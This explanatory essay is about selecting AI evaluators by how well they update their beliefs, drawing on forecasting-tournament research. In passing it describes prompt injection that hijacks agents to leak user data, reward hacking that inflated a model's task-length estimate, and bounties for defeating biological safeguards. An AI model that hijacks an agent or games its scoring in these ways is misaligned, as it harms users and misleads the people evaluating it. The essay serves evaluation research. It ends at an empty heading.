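# Screening AI evaluators by how they update their beliefs

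## What AI evaluators do and how they are chosen

AI evaluation means finding out what an AI system can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold. Some of this work is mechanical, with a program running the system through a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. The rest depends on judgement, and an evaluator is any person or model that supplies it. Raters score, label or compare large numbers of outputs. Red-teamers look for ways to make a system fail or to misuse it. Auditors weigh a body of evidence and reach a conclusion about a system or its developer.

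Organisations usually choose evaluators for their credentials, or because their first answers on a test match an answer key. Neither method measures how a person responds when the evidence changes, which happens often in evaluation. An attack that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon, or an impressive test score may turn out to rest on a shortcut. Organisations might therefore want to select evaluators for updating quality, meaning how closely the direction and size of their revisions match what the evidence warrants. Most of the research relevant to this proposal comes from outside AI, including forecasting tournaments, work on combining expert judgements, and studies of rater consistency.

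### Three tasks, and whether anyone learns the answer

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that OpenAI built from real work products, professionals from 44 occupations acted as raters. Each expert received a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, some by humans and some by models, and ranked the pieces. One comparison took over an hour on average. Some parts of the work can be checked, such as a spreadsheet calculation, but the overall ranking has no checkable answer because the experts also weighed things like structure and style. One expert's ranking can only be compared with another's. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, but these rates don't show who was right when graders disagreed. Raters' judgments of a model's factual claims are easier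 to check because somebody can usually look up the facts.

Red-teamers can sometimes find out whether they were right. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that rewards outsiders for reporting safety failures in its products (OpenAI, 2026). One kind of report concerns AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for instance in a web browser. An attacker plants text that hijacks the agent and makes it leak the user's private information. Such a report counts only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time, which a second person can check by repeating the attack. A report that a safeguard held is harder to check, because the safeguard may have been strong or the red-teamer may have run out of ideas. Only a later success by somebody else would settle it.

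Events may never show whether an auditor's conclusion was right. When OpenAI launched gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it ran experiments to test whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to a dangerous level of skill in biology or hacking. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and their recommendations led to changes in the experiments, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI rejected some of the recommendations and published its reasons. If the assessors had endorsed a conclusion that the model was safe to release, years without a disaster would not confirm it, because the model could be dangerous without any capable attacker choosing to use it.

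Evaluators occasionally learn part of the answer in time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR, an organisation that estimates how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. METR first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or its scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The second figure is better supported, but it is still an estimate, and there is no known correct answer to check it against.

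The jobs overlap. OpenAI also invites specialists to invent biological scenarios, much as red-teamers do, and try them on a model without the usual refusals. The specialists then score how much the model would help a novice.

### What the selectors look at

A selector can judge candidates by their credentials, which are degrees, licences, job titles and years of practice. Two other criteria are the accuracy of first impressions, meaning how often a candidate's initial answers on a test are right, and track record, meaning measured accuracy on earlier questions whose answers are now known. The fourth is updating quality, meaning how well a candidate revises a judgement in response to evidence. Unlike the other three, it requires the selector to see at least two judgements from the same person, with a piece of evidence in between.

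Credentials matter most where the work is specialised. Patwardhan and colleagues required at least four years in the occupation and a strong résumé, then added a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed in September 2026, lists peer-reviewed publications at leading machine-learning venues among the signs of a good candidate. OpenAI (2026) asks for name, affiliation and experience from applicants to a private programme that pays up to $50,000 for a single attack that defeats OpenAI's biological safeguards. But when Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, they found that practice ranged from stating no expertise requirement to using licensed professionals. Auditors may also face legal or professional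 rules on their qualifications.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates models on politics and news, makes the fullest argument for credentials in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*. It argues that a typical crowd rater cannot tell whether an answer about Iran's nuclear negotiations fairly represents the best arguments on each side, which seems right. The company also prefers experts with public reputations because it believes that people with reputations at stake are harder to pressure. But a reputation could also make experts less willing to update their beliefs, since those with decades of published opinions have more to lose from a visible change of mind. Forum AI wants people who can set aside their own priors, but it offers their careers as the evidence that they can.

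Rating firms rely more on tests. DataAnnotation, which pays contractors to assess AI outputs, admits people through a starter assessment that usually takes about an hour and that they cannot retake, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Prolific, which recruits participants for online studies, uses several tests for its AI work. Its *Participants skilled at AI tasks* describes one in which candidates find factual errors in a text and support each correction with a reference, and another in which they choose the best of several AI responses and justify the choice. For the professional benchmark *Xpertbench* (2026), experts took an exam in their field and then did a trial task for a senior colleague to review.

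Some screening tests have no answer key. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic, the researchers invited 405 red-teamers, most of them through a public application page. Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and the researchers admitted those with high scores. Agreement with other graders can also replace an answer key. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes graders of study participants' essays, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, who were told that they would have a better chance of a $10 bonus if their scores resembled those of other graders. This gives graders a reason to guess what the others will say, and if most of them share a mistake, a grader who notices it and reports it has a lower chance of the bonus.

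Many of these screens use track records, but usually weak ones. According to its *AI taskers* page, Prolific invites people to its assessment based on their approval rates and past performance. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025), in which people rated charts and other data graphics, admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97% over 100 or more projects. An approval rate records whether clients accepted the work, and clients who could not tell a right answer from a wrong one would have approved both. In 2026, the Alan Turing Institute accepted a record of finding real vulnerabilities as evidence from candidates for a security research post. Such a record is much closer to a measure of accuracy, because a software flaw can be demonstrated.

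None of these screening steps involves asking candidates for a judgement, giving them new evidence and scoring how the judgement changes. Xpertbench's reviewers sent some trial work back for revision, but they judged it on whether it met the standard. In the two to four interviews of the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* process, interviewers may well push back on candidates' answers, and a good interviewer would notice the response, but such informal impressions can't be compared across candidates. Outside scrutiny also creates little pressure to go further. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to disclose how many graders they used, where the graders work, how they were recruited and trained, and how much they agreed. A developer could disclose all of this without knowing whether its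 graders respond sensibly to evidence.

### How far a judgement should move

To call a revision too large or too small, one needs a standard for the right size. Bayes' rule provides it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a claim is true before considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

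Suppose a red-teamer reports a failure, and a colleague thinks there is a 20% chance that it is reproducible. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The colleague runs the attack once and it works. If a single run works 80% of the time when a failure is reproducible and 20% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 raises them from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50%.

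Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such reports, 20 describe reproducible failures, and 16 of those pass the single run. Of the other 80, 16 also pass by luck, so half of the 32 passing reports describe reproducible failures. If the run had failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, and the probability would have dropped to about 6%.

A colleague who jumps from 20% to 80% after the successful run has overreacted, probably by confusing the share of real failures that pass with the share of passes that are real failures. One who moves only to 25% has underreacted. But someone who began at 50% and moved to 80% has updated correctly, because multiplying odds of 1 by 4 gives odds of 4. Two people can follow the rule and still disagree if they started from different priors. The harder problem in practice is that evaluators have to estimate the likelihood ratio of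 evidence about AI systems.

### Scoring the probabilities themselves

Bayes' rule describes how to update a probability. To judge how good the probabilities are, forecasting researchers mostly use the Brier score. On its simpler scale, the score is the average squared gap between each forecast and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

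The other scale runs from 0 to 2 and adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome. On a yes-or-no question, the errors for "yes" and "no" are equal, so the score is exactly double that on the first scale. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on the first scale and 0.5 on the second. Brier scores below are on the 0 to 2 scale unless marked otherwise. On either scale, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability, so overconfidence and underconfidence both make the expected score worse.

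The Brier score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination, which *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2023) separates with a simple example. Suppose it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often it rains: it does rain on half the days with a 50% forecast. Only the first has any discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out true than to things that turn out false. The first forecaster's Brier score is 0 and the second's is 0.5. An evaluator who gives every reported failure a 50% chance, in a programme where half the reports hold up, is also perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone decide which report to investigate first.

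A third forecaster in the same place says 75% before wet days and 25% before dry ones. This person sorts the days perfectly but gives them the wrong probabilities, for a Brier score of 0.125. Anyone with the record can easily correct the error by reading "75%" as "100%" from then on. The forecasts of the person who always says 50% can't be corrected this way, because they don't distinguish one day from another. Foster and Hart add that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can guarantee good calibration by following a mechanical procedure, whatever the weather does. They conclude that calibration alone is a poor test of expertise. A discriminating evaluator with badly scaled numbers can therefore be a good choice for a selector, provided that enough answers come in to work out the correction.

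### Reliability and validity

Any screen is a measurement, so it can be unreliable or invalid. A reliable screen gives the same result when repeated, whether by the same person on another day or by a different person on the same material. A valid screen measures what it is supposed to measure. If a panel of raters all prefer longer answers, their scores would be reliable because they would agree with one another, but the scores would not be a valid measure of accuracy.

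*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical benchmark, applied both kinds of check to nine candidate grader models. To test reliability, it had each model grade three times, with a rule to exclude any model whose marks matched on fewer than 90% of items. It also compared each model's marks with a set of answers that physicians had reviewed and reconciled. This is closer to a test of validity, but it can be no better than the physicians' answers. Before reconciliation, agreement between the two physicians was only 0.756 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

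A test of how candidates update their beliefs would need to produce stable scores and predict how well people do the job. If a candidate's score in March is a poor guide to their score in April, it will not predict the quality of their audits either. Even if scores are stable, someone still has to find out whether high scorers make better evaluators. This is hardest for auditors, because their conclusions can so rarely be checked against a known answer.

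## How to measure whether someone updates well

Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, want to know whether a model got its high score on a coding test by exploiting a shortcut. Both read a transcript with a feature that is four times as likely when the model used a shortcut as when it didn't. Ana's probability that the model used a shortcut rises from 20% to 50%, and Ben's rises from 50% to 80%. Both have followed Bayes' rule, yet they are still 30 percentage points apart.

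Ana's and Ben's updates are the same size in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by 4 adds log 4, about 1.39, to the log-odds, so Ana goes from −1.39 to 0 and Ben from 0 to 1.39. A colleague, Cara, who started at 1% would only reach about 4% on the same evidence, but that is also a step of 1.39.

Updating quality depends only on how well these steps fit the evidence, so Ana, Ben and Cara all deserve full marks. But good updating can't guarantee a right answer. If the model did use a shortcut, Ben's Brier score is 0.08, Ana's is 0.5 and Cara's is 1.85. Cara would need four independent pieces of evidence this strong to get past 50%. If the model didn't use a shortcut, the transcript was misleading, and all three forecasts got worse even though each person updated perfectly. A selector therefore has to look at candidates' starting probabilities as well as their updates.

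Updating well is also different from updating a lot. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave language models up to 16 short pieces of evidence about a hypothesis and tracked how far their log-odds moved from the first forecast. The model whose log-odds moved furthest, a version of Qwen3, had the worst Brier score.

### Distance from the Bayesian answer

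The most direct measure of updating quality compares the step a person took with the step the evidence called for:

error = (log-odds after − log-odds before) − log(likelihood ratio)

The error is zero for a perfect update. If Ana had jumped from 20% to 80%, her log-odds would have risen by 2.77, twice the right amount, and her error would have been 1.39. The formula measures her update from her own prior, so starting lower than Ben doesn't add to her error.

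To check an update, a selector needs a probability from before the evidence, another from after it, and the correct likelihood ratio. In artificial problems, the test's designer knows the ratio because they decide how often a real failure passes a check, but nobody knows it for a real transcript. One could ask a language model to estimate it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried this in a forecasting system and found that asking for the logarithm of the ratio in a single step gave inflated values, often in the wrong direction. Scoring the evidence from 0 to 10 under each possible outcome separately, then taking the ratio, worked better. When pieces of evidence overlap, multiplying even good ratios together counts the shared part twice. Candidates who updated correctly would lose marks if the answer key contained these errors.

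Another option is to use the person's own likelihood ratio. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, a measure that Imran and colleagues introduced in 2025 to do this for language models. They read a model's prior, likelihoods and final belief from the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A selector would instead ask a human candidate how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, and how probable it is if the claim is false. This shows whether candidates apply their own reading of the evidence consistently, but not whether that reading is any good, since someone who takes a rumour for proof can still be coherent.

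A single error figure also hides the reason for a mistake. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, separate two possible reasons by adding exponents to Bayes' rule:

odds after = (odds before)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

A Bayesian has α = 1 and β = 1. An α below 1 means neglecting the prior, and an α above 1 means exaggerating it. A β below 1 means underreacting to the evidence, and a β above 1 means overreacting. In Ana's case, where the right answer is 50%, she would end at 67% with α = ½ and stay at 20% with α = 2. She would end at 33% with β = ½ and at 80% with β = 2. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) splits language models' belief changes in much the same way, into a reweighting of the prior and a weight on the evidence.

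In Ben's case α makes no difference, because his odds start at 1 and any power of 1 is 1. A test on which everybody starts at 50% therefore can't detect whether someone neglects the prior. A good test also needs evidence of several strengths. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in a controlled experiment, and again in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Such people would look excitable on a test with only weak evidence and stubborn on one with only strong evidence. If the selector averaged their errors across both kinds of evidence, the errors might cancel, so it is better to report them separately for each strength.

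### Counting and sizing the changes

Some measures need only the reports themselves. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used three of them on data from a four-year forecasting tournament and illustrates them with a forecaster who says 25%, enters 25% again, then says 45% and finally 9%. The frequency is 3, which includes the initial forecast but not the repeated one. The average size is the mean of the absolute changes, 20 and 36 points, or 28 points. The re-entry rate, the share of forecasts that repeat the one before, is one in four.

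These figures are easy to collect, and in the tournament the more accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes. But the figures don't account for the evidence each person had. Entering 25% again is correct only if nothing relevant has happened, and a small change is correct only if the new evidence is weak. Percentage points also distort how much evidence a change requires. Going from 50% to 60% takes a likelihood ratio of 1.5, while going from 89% to 99% takes one of about 12, yet both count as 10 points.

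### Gain in score from first to last report

Where the truth eventually comes out, a selector can ask how much a person's forecasts improved:

gain = Brier score of the first report − Brier score of the last report

This is easy to explain, and it measures something the selector cares about. But as a measure of updating quality, it gives strange results even for Ana and Ben, whose updates were identical and perfect. If the model did use a shortcut, Ana's score improves by 0.78, from 1.28 to 0.5, and Ben's improves by 0.42, from 0.5 to 0.08. If it didn't, Ana's score worsens by 0.42 and Ben's by 0.78.

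Some of this is luck, which averages out over many cases. The effect of the starting point remains, because people who start out badly wrong have more room to improve. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a related measure for language models. It also reports that the measure came out substantially higher when the people who wrote the evidence knew the outcome, and that checks of the evidence's content did not reveal this. A selector who writes up old cases for a test would have the same problem, because it is hard to describe a case neutrally once you know how it ended.

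### Excess movement

You can use excess movement to compare people with the Bayesian standard without an answer key or a likelihood ratio. It relies on the rule that a rational person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely they are to hold each. If you are at 60% but expect to be at 70% on average next week, you already have reason to be at 70% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

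The red-teaming example from earlier follows the rule. Before running the attack, the colleague at 20% has a 32% chance of ending at 50% and a 68% chance of ending at about 5.9%. The weighted average is 20%, which is the colleague's present belief.

Augenblick and Rabin use this rule to connect two quantities. The first is movement, the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability. The other is uncertainty, which they define as p(1 − p). It is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. (It is also half the Brier score that a well-calibrated person at p should expect.) Suppose someone moves from p to q. The movement is (q − p)², and the reduction in uncertainty is p(1 − p) − q(1 − q). Subtracting one from the other and simplifying gives:

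movement − uncertainty reduction = (2p − 1)(p − q)

Before the evidence arrives, p is known, so 2p − 1 is a fixed number. By the martingale rule, q equals p on average, so p − q averages zero, and so does the right-hand side. The same holds for every later step, and therefore for the total. A rational person's expected movement therefore equals their expected uncertainty reduction, whatever kind of evidence comes in. Someone who changes their mind a lot should, on average, become correspondingly more certain.

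In the colleague's case, both quantities are about 0.042. If a question is eventually settled, the final uncertainty is zero, so expected movement over the whole period equals the starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 for anyone who starts at 50%.

Now take an auditor whose probabilities run 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0.

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
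| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| Total | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The auditor's belief moved about twice as much as a rational person's would on average. Most of the excess comes from the fall from 0.8 to 0.4, a large change that left the auditor less certain.

### Why one sequence proves nothing

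A perfectly rational auditor could have produced those numbers if the evidence had likelihood ratios of 4, then one-sixth, then 13.5, followed by proof. The equality holds only on average, and this auditor may have met a confusing case.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement in one sequence is suspicious. They prove that a rational person who starts at 50% has total movement above 2.07 no more than 5% of the time, and their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31. The auditor's total of 0.51 is far below both figures. Low movement in a single sequence is never suspicious, because some kinds of evidence lead rational people to certainty in tiny steps.

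Averages over many questions are more informative because good and bad luck cancel out. Over 200 independent questions that start at 50%, a rational person's movement should total about 50, and it will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time, whatever the evidence is like. If our auditor averaged 0.51 over 200 questions, the total would be 102, and we could reject the idea that the auditor was updating rationally. With the same average over 20 questions, the total would be 10.2, well below the upper limit of 16.2, so we could not reject it.

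Those limits allow for the worst possible case. The paper's main test, which checks whether the average excess over all steps differs from zero, is more sensitive. The paper recommends it only when total movement is at least 3, and even then it needs a lot of data. In one simulation of people with a β of 1.2, a clear overreaction, the test detected the bias in 10% of samples with 10 sequences, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100. It also wrongly flags about 5% of rational people. The test would therefore reveal almost nothing about a candidate who works through ten cases in an afternoon. It is better suited to evaluators who have already logged probabilities over months of work, or to comparisons between large groups.

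### What excess movement shows in forecasters and markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made a total of 593,218 forecasts about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Overall, movement was 20% higher than uncertainty reduction, and it was higher for 64% of the volunteers. Careless reporting could produce the same pattern, but Augenblick and Rabin calculate that people who believed an event was 50% likely would have had to misreport that belief by around 13 percentage points, which they consider implausible.

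The excess was also a fairly stable trait. People's excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.23 with their excess movement in the second half, and at 0.71 among people who reported more often than average. So the measure can distinguish between individuals, but only when they have reported often.

Markets came closer to the rational standard. On Betfair, a British betting exchange, prices in about 286,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much, or only 1.2% too much excluding very small trades. This treats a market price as one person's belief, which is debatable. The win probabilities that the baseball site FanGraphs calculates by algorithm moved about 7% too little. The site bases them on similar situations in past games, so they would move too little if, for example, late leads had since become safer.

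A positive result suggests that someone overreacts to evidence or neglects the prior, since both errors tend to pull beliefs back towards 50%. Underreaction and an exaggerated prior tend to give a negative result. But different measures can disagree about the same people. Atanasov and colleagues, who also used tournament data, found excess movement of 0.074 per question among forecasters who made large changes and only 0.006 among those who made small ones, which suggests that the first group overreacted. But when they enlarged everyone's changes by 20 to 30%, the final forecasts became slightly more accurate, which suggests underreaction. Both results could be right if people move back and forth too much along the way but still end up short of what the evidence supports.

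### What excess movement misses

For someone selecting evaluators, the test's most serious gap is that a person who never updates can pass. Someone who says 50% on every question until the answer is revealed has a movement of 0.25 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.25 each time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test doesn't penalise people for ignoring evidence, and they defend this on the grounds that a rational person can fail to notice something, but an evaluator's job is to notice things.

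The measure also misses errors in any step that starts at exactly 50%, because 2p − 1 is then zero. Ben could have jumped to 99% because of the transcript, and his excess movement for that step would still have been zero. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out.

Noise causes the opposite problem by making rational people look irrational. If each report differs from the person's real belief by a random error with variance σ², every step gains 2σ² of spurious movement. Augenblick and Rabin find that the effect is small for modest errors. It matters more when someone else has to estimate the beliefs, as with language models. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, had five leading models choose batches of chemical and biological experiments, and used another model to infer their beliefs from their written reasoning.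 They first tested the method on a simulated rational agent whose beliefs they could read only with noise. The agent showed excess movement of 0.024 per step, which fell to about zero after they subtracted an estimate of the noise. With the same correction, all five models still overreacted to new data.

Akke and colleagues also used a second test of the martingale rule. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting each change of belief against the belief before it and measuring the slope. A rational person's slope is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, so the person becomes more entrenched. The paper reports positive slopes in 51 of 54 set-ups in which language models reasoned step by step about forecasts, contested opinions or whether to accept a scientific paper. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and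 0.103 for opinions. With a slope of 0.1, the average change in belief is six percentage points higher when a model starts at 80% than when it starts at 20%.

Noise can't explain those positive slopes, because it pushes the slope below zero. The contrast with Akke and colleagues more likely comes from the task. The models that became entrenched were mostly reasoning further about material they already had, while the models that overreacted were receiving new experimental results. Anyone screening a model as an evaluator should therefore test it on the kind of updating the job involves. The slope, like excess movement, is zero for a model that never updates its beliefs.

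### Is a steady drift a sign of bad updating?

Many forecasters believe that a rational person's probabilities should move up and down at random. On this view, someone who goes from 50% to 46%, then 43%, then 39% is updating too slowly, because an observer could guess the direction of the next change. If they were right, selectors could measure updating simply by counting how often a candidate's changes go the same way.

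But the martingale rule only concerns the average of tomorrow's beliefs, so the direction of the next change can be highly predictable even when the forecasts are exactly right. The rule allows a high chance of a small fall if a low chance of a large rise balances it. Suppose an evaluator has to forecast whether anyone will break a new safeguard within ten weeks, and each week an unbroken safeguard has a 6.7% chance of being broken. The right forecast is 50% at the start, 46% after one week without a break, 29% after five, and 7% after nine. In the first week, the forecast has a 93% chance of falling to 46% and a 7% chance of jumping to 100%, which averages 50%.

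Excess movement handles this case correctly if there are enough questions. Ten quiet weeks produce total movement of only 0.03, against an uncertainty reduction of 0.25. In the half of cases where someone does break the safeguard, movement averages about 0.47, so average movement across both halves is 0.25, which matches the uncertainty reduction.

Questions with deadlines are the clearest example, and they are common. In the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, timing mattered for 92% of the questions. Of those that could end in either change or the status quo, 77% ended in the status quo. Good forecasters should have gradually lowered their probability of change on most of them.

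Drift is also normal without a deadline. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim should expect that the next piece of evidence will probably support it, because they think the claim is more likely to be true than false. If each piece of evidence points toward the truth three times out of four, their confidence has a 5/8 chance of rising to 90% and a 3/8 chance of falling to 50%. The average is still 75%, but a rise is more likely than a fall. The two directions should be equally likely only when the person starts at 50% or the situation is balanced in some other way.

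Slow updaters' forecasts drift, so a steady drift is weak evidence of slow updating. Averages over many questions are better evidence. If a person forecasts 80% on a set of questions and their later reports on those questions average 85%, or the events happen 90% of the time, they were too cautious at 80%.

The same mistake can make a poor evaluator look gifted. For example, a panel might correctly give each of ten claims an 80% chance, while one member gives each 95%. Eight turn out true, and on those eight the panel's forecasts drift up towards the member's, so the member seems to have anticipated the change. Yet the member's average Brier score is 0.365, which is worse than the 0.32 for the panel's original forecasts, because the member loses more on the two false claims than they gain on the eight true ones.

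## What forecasting tournaments show about updating and accuracy

Measuring how people update is worthwhile only if it predicts who will be right. Testing that requires many people, many questions that eventually get answered, and a record of every change of mind. Nobody seems to have collected such a record for AI evaluators. The best substitute comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. It won the 2011–2015 forecasting tournament run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Most published findings on updating and accuracy come from this one dataset, so papers with matching findings are often based on the same people.

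### How the tournament worked

A typical question was whether something would happen by a deadline, such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Volunteers could enter a probability at any time and change it until the question closed. The organisers calculated a Brier score for each day from the volunteer's latest forecast, then averaged the daily scores. Somebody who answered in the first week and never updated was still being scored on that first answer months later. Because people chose their own questions, and some questions were harder than others, Atanasov and colleagues compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

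The study covered 515 people who worked alone, could not see anyone else's forecasts, and had changed their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions lasted a median of 81 days. The average person answered 113 of them and made two forecasts on each, a first forecast and one change. The average change was 20 percentage points.

The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured updating on one half and accuracy on the other, and then swapped the halves. They repeated this with 50 different splits. Measuring both on the same questions would have guaranteed part of the result, because a bad first forecast raises a person's error and also leaves them with a long way to move.

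### Habits that predict accuracy

People's updating habits were stable from one half of their questions to the other. The correlation between halves was 0.98 for how often they changed their forecasts, 0.83 for how often they re-entered the same number, and 0.79 for the size of their changes. Accuracy was slightly less stable, at 0.75. A selector who has watched someone handle a few dozen questions therefore has a good idea of how that person will handle the next few dozen, at least in the same period and on the same kind of question.

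These habits also predicted accuracy on the other half. The table gives the coefficients from three regressions. A negative coefficient means people with more of that trait made smaller errors. The last row gives the share of the variation in accuracy that each set of measures explains.

| Measure | Updating and training | With psychological tests added | With track record added instead |
|---|---|---|---|
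| Frequency of changes | −0.079 | −0.060 | −0.037 |
| Size of changes | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Re-entry rate | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Fluid intelligence | | −0.064 | |
| Track record (past error) | | | 0.173 |
| Variation explained | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The first regression predicts a Brier score of 0.36 for an untrained forecaster with average habits. With changes of 10 points instead of 20, the predicted score improves to 0.33, and with changes of 31 points it worsens to 0.39. Frequency matters about as much. Making 2.8 forecasts per question also gives 0.33, and making 1.1 gives 0.39. Always saying 50% would score 0.5, so these differences are useful but not enormous.

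Adding track record raises the explained variation from 0.28 to 0.57. But a track record that correlates at 0.75 with later accuracy would explain about 0.56 by itself, since the explained share is the square of the correlation. On that rough calculation, knowing how someone updates adds about one percentage point to the variation that a long track record explains. The updating coefficients stay statistically significant in the third regression, so updating habits do carry some separate information, but it would be of little use to a selector who already has a long track record.

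Atanasov and colleagues divided forecasters into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median in how often they updated and in how large their updates were. Those who made small, frequent updates were more accurate than those who made large, infrequent ones, with an average Brier score of 0.292 against 0.432. About 0.12 of the 0.14 gap came from discrimination, the ability to tell which events will happen, and only 0.02 came from calibration. Discrimination is harder to add afterwards than calibration, as the earlier rain example showed.

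The pattern partly held among the best forecasters. Each season the organisers named the top 2% "superforecasters" and moved them into teams. The 175 superforecasters in the data averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per change. Those who made smaller changes were still more accurate, by almost the same margin as in the main sample (a coefficient of 0.100). The coefficient for update frequency shrank to −0.053, too small to distinguish from zero in a group that size. An extra update probably helps less when a forecaster has already made several.

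### Starting well and improving later

Small changes and frequent changes go with accuracy for different reasons. Atanasov and colleagues showed this by scoring people's first and last forecasts separately.

The size of people's updates predicted the error of their first forecasts (coefficient 0.121) more strongly than the error of their last ones (0.044). People who made small updates started close to the right answer, so they had less need to change their forecasts. How often people updated had almost no relation to the error of their first forecasts (0.007), but frequent updaters had much lower error in their last ones (−0.181).

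The people who updated often also differed somewhat from those who updated in small steps. Frequent updaters logged in more, clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on a questionnaire about open-mindedness. Small-step updaters didn't stand out in these ways, but they scored higher on tests of fluid intelligence, meaning reasoning with unfamiliar patterns and numbers. In Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*, Atanasov compares the frequent updaters to Aesop's tortoise and the small-step updaters to the hare. The article opens with the interview question about a time you changed your mind. Candidates usually answer with a story of sudden revelation, so employers who reward such stories favor a kind of updating that the best forecasters seldom do.

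These results complicate selecting people by how well they update. The size of a person's changes predicts accuracy better than their frequency does, but largely because it reflects how good the person's first forecast was. Frequency looks more like a measure of real updating, but some of its advantage comes from timing, because people who update often make their last forecast late, when the answer is easier to see. In an analysis of individual forecasts, error fell by 0.73 standard deviations from the opening of a question to its close, while each additional forecast, at a given point in time, cut it by only about 0.01. Frequent updaters kept an advantage of roughly 0.1 after this adjustment. They were therefore better forecasters, but much of their improvement came from forecasting again later.

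### Would smaller changes help?

The tournament data suggest that telling everyone to make smaller changes would backfire, even if accurate people make small changes. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everybody's forecasts as if each change had been larger or smaller. For example, if someone went from 25% to 45% and then to 9%, making each change 30% larger would take them from 25% to 51% and then to about 4%.

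Shrinking the changes made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20 to 30% gave the improvement described earlier, which was only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger changes and 25% with smaller ones. Even people who made small changes would have gained a little from larger ones. Selecting people made much more difference than adjusting their numbers. Final forecasts had an average score of 0.22 among people who made small changes and 0.29 among people who made large ones.

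The organisers also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training. It covered finding base rates (how often similar events have happened before), combining conflicting sources and revising forecasts when news arrives. The training improved accuracy by 8 to 10% in each season. When trained participants revised a forecast, they changed it by 12% less than untrained participants did, although nobody had told them to make small changes. They also made about 15% more forecasts, but that difference could have been due to chance.

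Atanasov and colleagues estimate that 29% of the training's effect on accuracy came from smaller changes to forecasts. This estimate should be treated with caution because they randomised the training, not the size of the changes. If learning about base rates gave people better first forecasts, they would have made smaller changes afterwards even if those changes didn't improve accuracy themselves. Atanasov and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and it fits the finding that small changes are a sign of a good first forecast. The experiment does show that an hour of teaching can alter both accuracy and updating habits, so a selector who measures candidates before training them may be measuring something that training would have changed anyway.

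### Updating against the alternatives

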